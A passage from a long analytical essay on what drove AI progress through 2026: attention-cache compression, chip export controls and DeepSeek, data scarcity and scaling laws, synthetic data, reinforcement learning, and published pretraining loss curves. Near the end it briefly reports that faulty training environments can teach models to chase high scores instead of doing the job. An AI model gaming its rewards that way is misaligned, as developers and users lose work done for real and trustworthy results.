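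The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. Layers are the successive stages of the model, each with its own attention heads. Take a model with 80 layers and 64 heads of size 128, which stores each number in 16 bits, or 2 bytes:

2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes

That is about 2.6 MB per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, needs about 262 GB. Holding the cache for that one user would take four of the largest A100s, not counting the memory for the model itself.

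Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, proposed that all the attention heads in a layer share one set of keys and values while keeping their own queries. In a small translation model, this cut the time to write each token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while the BLEU score fell only from 26.7 to 26.5. Because the method could reduce quality and make training unstable, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, tried a compromise in which they divided the heads into groups and gave each group one set of keys and values. With eight groups, their model's time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, and its average score on seven tasks fell only from 47.2 to 47.1. Developers could convert an existing model by giving it 5 percent more training.

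The Chinese company DeepSeek took another approach, called latent attention. The model learns to compress the keys and values of all the heads into one shorter list of numbers, and stores only that list. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) traces the method to DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model, and reports that latent attention performs better than ordinary attention while using far less memory.

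| Method | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for all 64 heads | 2.6 MB | 262 GB |
| Eight groups | 0.33 MB | 33 GB |
| One shared set | 0.04 MB | 4 GB |
| Latent attention in DeepSeek-V3 | 0.07 MB | 7 GB |

The first three rows are for the example model. DeepSeek-V3 has a different number of layers and heads, so the last row is only a rough comparison.

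The memory shortage probably did not lead to the invention of these methods. Shazeer's idea was available in 2019, but Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, points out that researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern. It became important as models grew. Ainslie and colleagues mention that another programmer, Markus Rabe, had independently developed grouped attention. If either had given up, other developers would probably still have had the method at about the same time.

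Longer conversations soon used up much of the saving. Even with eight groups, the example model would need 328 GB of memory for a million tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in October 2026, can handle about a million. To reduce the resources this takes, Moonshot replaced some of the model's attention layers with sparse ones, which compare only some of the tokens, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, a report on the Chinese news site IT Home.

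### Good ideas on the wrong hardware

Hardware limits can also hold back good ideas. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had worked out their essentials by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to running large networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. Hooker notes that a year later researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. The lack of suitable hardware helps to explain the long gap after LeCun's cheque reader.

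Hooker also discusses capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2017 to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. Two Google engineers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, found that the unusual calculations in these networks ran poorly on GPUs and TPUs. Researchers therefore couldn't easily test large capsule networks, though these might have disappointed anyway.

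The transformer may itself have succeeded because it suited the available hardware. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that an attention layer needs arithmetic proportional to n²d, for a text of n tokens each represented by d numbers, while a recurrent layer needs nd². If d is 1,000 and the text has 100,000 tokens, the recurrent layer does 100 times less arithmetic. Recurrent networks lost out because GPUs can't do that arithmetic in parallel. With a different kind of chip, researchers might have spent the past decade improving them.

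This makes the successful methods a biased sample, for the same reason that the famous data overloads were. FlashAttention has a paper and many users, but nobody can list the ideas that researchers dropped because the first experiment ran too slowly. Chip design can strengthen this bias, because once a company has spent billions on chips that multiply tables of numbers, a new idea has a much better chance if it relies on that operation.

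### DeepSeek and the chip export controls

In October 2022 the US government banned the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. Because the ban restricted Chinese developers but not American ones, it offers a rough natural experiment on how scarcity affects invention.

Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip for the Chinese market. The two were almost equally fast at the arithmetic used in AI, but the links between H800s in the same machine carried 400 GB a second instead of the H100's 900. A year later, the US government banned the H800 as well. By then DeepSeek had a supply of H800s, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the chips influenced the model's design.

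DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many smaller networks ("experts"), only a few of which process each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training takes about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes 2,448 billion. The drawback is that the experts sit on different chips, so the system has to keep sending tokens between them.

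DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of work into reducing that traffic and the delays it caused, to compensate for the H800's slow links. They restricted each token to experts on at most four machines. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes DualPipe, a schedule that lets chips calculate with one batch of data while the links carry another. Suppose calculation and communication each take 10 milliseconds per batch. Doing one after the other takes 20 milliseconds, but if they overlap completely, the chips finish a batch every 10. The engineers also wrote their own low-level communication software and saved enough memory to avoid a common method of splitting a model across chips, which relies heavily on fast links.

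The export controls explain DeepSeek's other methods less well. Shazeer and colleagues at Google had already published a mixture of experts for language in 2017. DeepSeek stored many numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, but Nvidia had built its chips to support that. Latent attention addressed a memory problem that every developer had. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek estimated that models' memory needs were growing by more than 1,000 percent a year, while the capacity of fast memory was growing by less than 50 percent.

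The final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. Josephson compares this with 30.84 million hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on better chips. Not all of this elevenfold difference came from scarcity. Meta could also have built a mixture of experts, as DeepSeek did, but chose a simpler design because it was easier to train. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out the experiments before the final run.

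Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the change in China's chip supply to more efficient training, cheaper use of models and the boom in open models. A 2024 paper by Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei gives some reason for caution about such claims. They used patents to measure how far US and Chinese technology had separated in different fields, and associated greater separation with more patents in China but lower productivity and market values for Chinese firms. Their results suggest that a country can invent more while its companies do worse, but they studied technology in general over two decades, so the results can't settle what happened in AI after 2022.

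### A large compute gap and a small capability gap

Chinese developers have kept up to some extent despite having fewer chips, as one might expect if scarcity had made them much more inventive.

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the company's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate combines chip sales figures with an estimate of the site's available power based on satellite images of cooling equipment. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly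 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

The gap between models is much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after a public proprietary model each open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. The real lead of US companies may be longer, because neither comparison includes unreleased models.

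On the rough figures given earlier, effective compute grows about fourteenfold a year, so 93 days of progress is worth only about a factor of two. Better methods could explain part of the difference between a factor of two in models and a factor of 14 in data centres, but Chinese developers have also had more computing power than the Horinger site suggests. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies, the silicon at the heart of a chip, that reached Huawei through a proxy company in breach of the controls. Together they had about the computing power of a million H100s. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the *South China Morning Post*, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of another million H100s in 2026, rising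 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

Limited access to chips is only one reason a model may lag. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although the export controls do not restrict Amazon's chip purchases in the United States.

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the comparison even harder. Suppose an American company uses 100 units of compute to build a model, and a Chinese company nearly matches it by using 10 units to train its own model on the first model's answers. The second company seems ten times as efficient, but its result depended on the first company's 100 units. Its success would show that catching up with an existing model takes far less compute, but it would show very little about how quickly anyone can advance on a small compute budget.

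US companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling US models on a large scale. A commentary on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), says that Chinese developers released little of note for more than two months after US companies tightened their defences, and that many people took the silence as proof that they had relied on distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro then narrowed the gap again. Neither the silence nor the recovery is strong evidence, because two months is a short time between major models and Moonshot could have gathered any outputs it wanted before the defences improved.

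Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, reports that in November 2026 the US government and US companies moved to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. If the measures work, the next Chinese models will depend much more on what their developers can do with Chinese hardware, and may provide a cleaner test of whether shortages produce better methods.

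### Direction and pace

Shortages have strongly influenced what AI researchers invent. Google built a chip for running neural networks when it expected to run out of capacity for them, and DeepSeek's engineers worked on communication between chips because theirs had slow links. Cases in which a shortage sped up progress overall are much harder to find.

Most of the methods came from organisations with plenty of money. Google researchers produced the TPU, the transformer and both ways of sharing keys and values. FlashAttention is the main exception. Dao and colleagues developed it at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo, but they too had access to one of the best GPUs then available. Developers also need money to encounter some of these limits. For example, only laboratories that can afford to run an 80-layer model have to find 262 GB for its cache. Josephson argues that the most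 valuable algorithms tend to need large amounts of compute to develop and test, and expects export controls to slow progress without stopping it.

Huawei's chip plans show how long it can take to invent a way around a shortage. Export controls keep Huawei from using the most advanced manufacturing processes, so it is developing LogicFolding, which stacks circuits vertically to fit more on a chip. Epoch AI reports that the first AI chip to use it won't arrive until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable fast memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times, so a shortage of computing power would hold Huawei back even as its memory shortage eased.

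A shortage in one country could still speed up progress worldwide. Suppose export controls halve Chinese developers' compute from 1 unit to 0.5, and in response they find a method that needs 30 percent less compute for the same result. They can now do what would previously have taken 0.71 units, so they are still worse off than before the controls. But if they publish the method, American developers with 10 units can do what would previously have taken 14.3. The American gain, equivalent to 4.3 units, is much larger than the Chinese loss of 0.29.

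DeepSeek has published its methods in detail, so American developers could have adopted them. The gain from scarcity would last only as long as those developers would otherwise have gone without the methods. They already had mixtures of experts, and two people arrived at grouped attention independently. American developers were also spending heavily to make their models cheaper to train and run. The export controls may well have brought some efficient methods forward by several months, but the delay they imposed on Chinese developers is easier to see.

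## What happened when good training data became scarce?

People write new web pages far more slowly than companies add computing power. A shortage of text would affect all AI developers, because they collect it from the same public web, whereas export controls kept chips from only some of them.

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI compared the stock of text with the growth of training datasets. They concluded that developers would probably use up the high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026. They revised this forecast in June 2024. By then researchers had found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could perform as well as those trained on hand-picked sources, and that a model could usefully train on the same text several times. Villalobos and colleagues now estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300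 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The date when developers run out of text depends partly on how they balance training costs against running costs. A small model is cheap to run, and developers can keep improving it by training it on far more text than its size would normally justify. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, although about 20 per parameter would have made the best use of the training compute. Companies that save money this way run out of text sooner.

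By the end of 2024, many people thought pretraining was close to its limit. In December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and noted that companies were turning to reasoning instead. In April 2025, OpenAI researchers discussing GPT-4.5 said that data had become a tighter limit than compute for parts of the work.

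### How much loss a fixed supply of text leaves

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the trade-off between model size and text into a formula in 2022. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third from finite text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

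DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993, so most of the avoidable loss came from too little text. With roughly the same compute, DeepMind could train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. DeepMind built this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

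Now suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens and can't get any more. The data term is

410.7 / (15 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.084

A larger model cannot reduce that 0.08 of loss, because the data term does not depend on model size. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size term is only 0.046. Making the model ten times larger would lower the loss by 0.025, while training it on ten times more text would lower it by 0.040. Even training on the full 300 trillion tokens would leave a data term of 0.036.

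These constants were unreliable. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published formula fitted it poorly, because the DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, the data term at 15 trillion tokens shrinks to about 0.03, while the size term for the 405-billion-parameter model hardly changes, at 0.044, so this developer would now gain more from a bigger model than from more text.

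Two fits to much the same experiments therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a developer with 15 trillion tokens is short of text. Both also extrapolate far beyond most of the training runs they are based on, and both treat every token as equally useful, which developers had good reason to doubt.

### Getting more from the same text

The cheapest response to a data shortage is to use the same data again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured in 2023 how quickly this stops working. If a developer has U different tokens and repeats them R times after the first reading, their results imply

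effective tokens ≈ U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

Training a model on the same data four times is worth about 3.7 times as much as training on it once. Forty passes are worth only about 15 times as much as one, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times as much. A developer with 15 trillion tokens could train on them four times and do almost as well as one with 56 trillion.

Developers also became more selective. In 2024 researchers at Hugging Face used a large Llama model to score about 460,000 web pages for their educational value. They trained a small program to imitate the scores, ran it over a collection of 15 trillion tokens, and kept 1.3 trillion. A test model trained on the selected pages scored 37 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, compared with 33 percent for one trained on the unselected pages. Such filtering saves compute but discards more than nine-tenths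 of the text. A developer with very large amounts of compute would then have to train on the remaining text many times.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much improvements in datasets have contributed to better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public dataset from that year. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published their methods in full. The earliest dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The makers of the latest dataset trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

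Patel and Han then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, because losses can't be fairly compared between models that learned from different text. At a budget of 10^19 operations, data improvements over the six years had raised efficiency 12.0-fold, meaning that switching to the 2025 data let them reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute. Model improvements had raised efficiency 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, and multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44-fold, or nearly 1.9-fold a year.

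This result reflects the quality of text more than a shortage of it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^19 operations uses about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 dataset already had about 9 billion, so none of these models needed more text than was available.

The leading models also use millions of times more training compute, and Patel and Han give several reasons why the balance may differ at that scale. Small models can't store much, so the quality of their training data matters a great deal, while a large model may be able to learn from a mixture of good and bad pages. Strict filtering also forces a large model to repeat its data dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger, less filtered collection. Much of the work on model design went into making huge training runs possible at all. Small runs never reach the memory limits that led to FlashAttention, so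 they show little benefit from it.

### Making data that nobody had written

Developers can also use a model to write new training text, called synthetic data, often by rewording existing pages. In 2025 Moonshot described an experiment in which it trained one version of a model on the same encyclopedia text ten times and another on ten different rewordings of that text, once each. On a test of short factual questions, the first version scored 23.8 percent and the second 28.9 percent. The rewordings contained no new facts, but the varied wording helped the model learn the facts in the text.

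A model that learns only from other models' output can get worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models trains on text from the one before, rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear first, and the text eventually turns into nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original human text and adding model-written text to it avoided this collapse. Since developers can keep their old data, the danger is smaller than the first result suggested.

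Generating synthetic data takes computing power. A model uses about 2 operations per parameter to generate a token, and training on that token takes about 6. If the generating model and the model being trained are the same size, generating the text adds about a third to the computation needed for training. If the developer keeps only one token in four, generation takes about 8 operations per parameter for each token kept, which is more than the 6 needed to train on it.

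Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs even less human writing. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without human-written solutions. The model tried each problem several times, a program checked the answers, and training made the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that scored above the group's average. On AIME, an American mathematics contest, it went from solving 15.6 percent of problems on the first attempt to solving 71.0 percent.

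Reinforcement learning also replaces a shortage of data with a need for more compute. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, it might generate 10,000 tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information and much less if it nearly always fails. The method also works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress sped up with reasoning models mainly on measures of mathematics and programming, and warned that it may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

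To go beyond contest problems, companies pay people to build training environments, which combine a place for the model to practise with a program that marks the result. For example, a company might take software as it was before somebody fixed a bug, ask the model to fix the bug, and then run the software's own tests. For work that no program can mark, companies hire lawyers, doctors and other experts to write tasks and grading rules.

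The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion that year on experts and training environments, rising to $8 billion in 2030. Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying the experts more than $1.5 million a day.

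Ordinary text has become more expensive too. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that within about a year, websites had closed off more than a quarter of the most important and best-maintained sources in one widely used dataset. Part of the shortage therefore came from publishers' decisions rather than a lack of text.

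### Did each breakthrough open a new source of data?

In a 2025 essay, *There Are No New Ideas in AI… Only New Datasets*, the AI researcher Jack Morris argued that access to new data explains the field's main advances better than new methods do. The neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest used a huge set of labelled photographs. Transformers made it practical to train on the text of the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback let models learn from people's judgements about which of two answers was better, and reasoning models learned from programs that check answers. Morris suggested that the next advance might come from video or robots.

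If this is right, a data shortage would be the main limit on AI, and getting around it would be the main cause of progress. Patel and Han's 12.0-fold gain fits the first part of the argument. But these sources existed for some time before anyone used them much. Researchers published the labelled photographs in 2009, three years before the winning network. The web was more than 20 years old when the transformer appeared, and programmers had been using software to check code for decades. Like the Pentagon's drone video, each source became valuable only once researchers had a method and enough computing power to learn from it.

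### What the loss records show

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how much progress the leading companies were still making in pretraining. Then Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, lists many of the figures. The capability scores are from Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

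| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company tested its models on its own data.

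OpenAI's curve was nearly flat for a long time. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4, had hardly improved on it in pretraining, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. An analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham dates the sudden speed-up to February 2026. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.115 in 21 months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, that would have taken more than five years. The typical probability that OpenAI's models gave to the true next token rose from about 40 percent for GPT-4o to about 47 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

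Anthropic's loss curve bends more gently. Loss fell by 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (0.279), then by 0.025 a year to Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250). Over the next seven months it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year, counting unreleased internal models. The released models improved only about half as much in that time, reaching 0.237 with Fable 5.2.

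According to METR, as reported in the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in the years before, while Anthropic's kept falling.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell so suddenly

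The simplest explanation, from gw, is that OpenAI combined its delayed research in the model finished around March 2026. The company may then have used idle computing power for a series of larger training runs. The timing is plausible, since the largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, and five or six months passed between that model and GPT-6.2.

Larger runs can't account for much of the fall by themselves. According to notes on OpenAI's discussion of *GPT 4.5*, each whole version number in the company's naming convention stands for a hundredfold increase in compute, so half a step is about tenfold. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, that increase produced a fall of roughly 0.03. A further fall of 0.115 would take about four more tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. At fivefold annual growth, training compute increases only about 17-fold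 in 21 months. This is a rough calculation from a single model, and GPT-4.5 may have gained unusually little from its compute because it was short of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would answer the question much better.

Evidence from other companies also suggests that much of the progress came from better methods and data. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, often far less. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how a start-up without a large supply of chips matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000.

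AI may have helped the researchers find such methods, but Anthropic denies that it played a large part in Mythos Preview's gains. The company interviewed people who had worked on the model and attributed the gains to "human research, not AI assistance", in a statement quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic also admitted that it could not publish the details that would support this. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* similarly argues that AI has made researchers across the field noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Neither source settles what happened at OpenAI later in 2026.

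The break could also come partly from the way OpenAI measured loss. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break, but he notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects loss because loss is an average per token. Suppose a model divides a passage into 100 tokens with a total loss of 90, or 0.90 per token. A better model divides the same passage into 90 longer tokens with a total loss of 85. It predicts the passage better, but its loss per token is higher, at 0.94. Some of the flat period may therefore hide real progress, which would make the later fall look more sudden than it was.

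OpenAI's staff like to test models on the company's own code because it isn't on the web, so a model can't have memorised it. But the result also depends on how much code the model was trained on. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the dull details that can still improve pretraining. If OpenAI increased that share in 2026, its models' loss on code would have fallen faster than their loss on other kinds of text.

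Catching up on delayed work is the best-supported explanation, but it is compatible with the others. The delayed research could have included better data, which would have made larger runs worthwhile again. The size of the change is also uncertain, since METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times depending on how its researchers fit the trend.

### Why capability did not jump with it

The capabilities of OpenAI's models did not suddenly start improving several times faster, as might have been expected if its pretraining did. Techkoll reports that METR found no break at that point in the ECI or in METR's own capability index.

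In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that one reason is that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, as when they work through a problem before answering. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks even if its pretraining loss barely changes, and both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly. Suppose capability rises by 14 points in each of two years, with 12 points from better reasoning and 2 from pretraining in the first year, then 5 from reasoning and 9 from pretraining in the second. The capability index would rise at a steady pace even though progress in pretraining more than quadrupled.

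METR presents this as a possible explanation in a note that has had less review than its reports, but the earlier figures fit it well. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, because o3 had large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7 had the same loss, but their scores differed by more than 10 points.

### Did the shortage help or hurt?

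The shortage probably slowed pretraining for a while, but it can't be the whole reason for OpenAI's flat period. Anthropic had access to much the same web, and its loss fell from 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. OpenAI's trouble scaling up its training runs better explains the difference between the two companies.

Overall progress did not slow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, just as people began to say that pretraining had hit a wall. Developers had found another way to improve their models, and for a time it worked better than the old way.

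The move to reinforcement learning looks like innovation induced by the data shortage, but OpenAI published work on training models to check solutions to mathematics problems in 2021, before Villalobos and colleagues first forecast that shortage. Companies with unlimited text would still have wanted models that could do mathematics and write working software, and training on web pages alone had not produced them. The shortage gave developers another reason to put money and staff into reinforcement learning, but nothing in the record shows that they would otherwise have missed it, or how much later they would have pursued it.

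A commenter in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 online discussion, argued that reinforcement learning was producing a one-time boost as companies raised its compute to the level of pretraining. The commenter expected the boost to move the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Capability scores have kept rising since, but pretraining also recovered in 2026, so it's unclear whether the prediction was wrong. Patel and Han write that the main source of pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data can't replace new human text, although they have no particular reason to expect this.

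The workarounds have made developers depend more on money and computing power. Developers could once download web text for almost nothing. Now they pay for experts to write tasks, engineers to build environments, and chip time to generate text and run millions of attempts. Faulty environments also create a new kind of risk. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, and 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a scoring error in even one can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing the job. The company has linked some recent problems with its models' behaviour to faulty environments.

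Good data is still scarce for work that takes a long time to judge. A company can have a model attempt 100,000 coding problems overnight and a program mark them all. It can't use the same method to teach a model to run a hospital department for a year, because the results arrive too slowly and bad attempts would hurt patients. It can build a simulated hospital, but somebody has to know enough about real hospitals to make the simulation accurate.

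## How much of the progress was bought with money?

Developers overcame much of the data shortage by spending money, and rich organisations produced most of the inventions that eased processing limits. Growth accounting offers a way to estimate how much of AI's progress came from spending. Economists use it to divide a country's growth among inputs such as workers and machines, and they credit the rest to better methods.

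### A rough account of the growth

According to Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, training compute has grown fivefold a year, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Each dollar must therefore have bought about 5 / 3.5 = 1.43 times as much computing as the year before, which is close to the 49 percent annual gain in chips' performance per dollar.

Spending and cheaper computing multiply each other, so their shares have to come from logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

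spending's share of compute growth = ln 3.5 / ln 5 = 1.25 / 1.61 ≈ 78%

The remaining input is algorithmic efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collects test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It fits them to a version of DeepMind's scaling formula in which each year makes a model perform as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. The fit gives the eight-month halving time mentioned earlier, a gain of roughly threefold a year.

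Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year (3.5 × 1.43 × 3). Higher spending accounts for about 46 percent of that growth, cheaper computing for 13 percent and better algorithms for 41 percent.

These shares also give a first estimate of progress without the extra money. A developer whose budget had stayed the same since 2020 would have gained 1.43 × 3 = 4.3-fold a year. After six years, it would have reached the point the leaders reached after a little more than three. This assumes that other people's spending did not speed up the invention of better algorithms, and that those algorithms work just as well on a small budget.

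The figures also cover different periods, because Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, when Epoch AI's chip trend begins. Training cost covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it, so it leaves out most of what a developer spends on research. "Algorithms" here includes better data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger part of the gain in small models.

### Estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold

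The figure for algorithms is by far the least certain. In Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho collected estimates of the yearly gain that ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's own best guess was tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold.

Ho also criticised the 2024 study he had led. Its statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

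Some of the highest estimates measure something slightly different. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least compute that any model has needed to match a capability level. Catching up takes far less compute than leading, so this figure is a poor measure of how fast the leaders improve.

At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that algorithms improved 1.6-fold a year with model size and data held constant. The estimate is based on records from a public competition in which contestants train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips.

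Putting these estimates into the same calculation gives very different answers:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Spending | Cheaper computing | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach, small models) | 60% | 17% | 23% |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, rounded) | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 10-fold (Ho's guess in 2026) | 32% | 9% | 59% |
| 60-fold (MIRI, catching up) | 22% | 6% | 72% |

Several well-known estimates put algorithmic progress near threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025). But the threefold estimate comes from the prices companies charge to run models, not from the compute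 needed to train them. The price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. There is no strong reason why training and running models should improve at the same rate.

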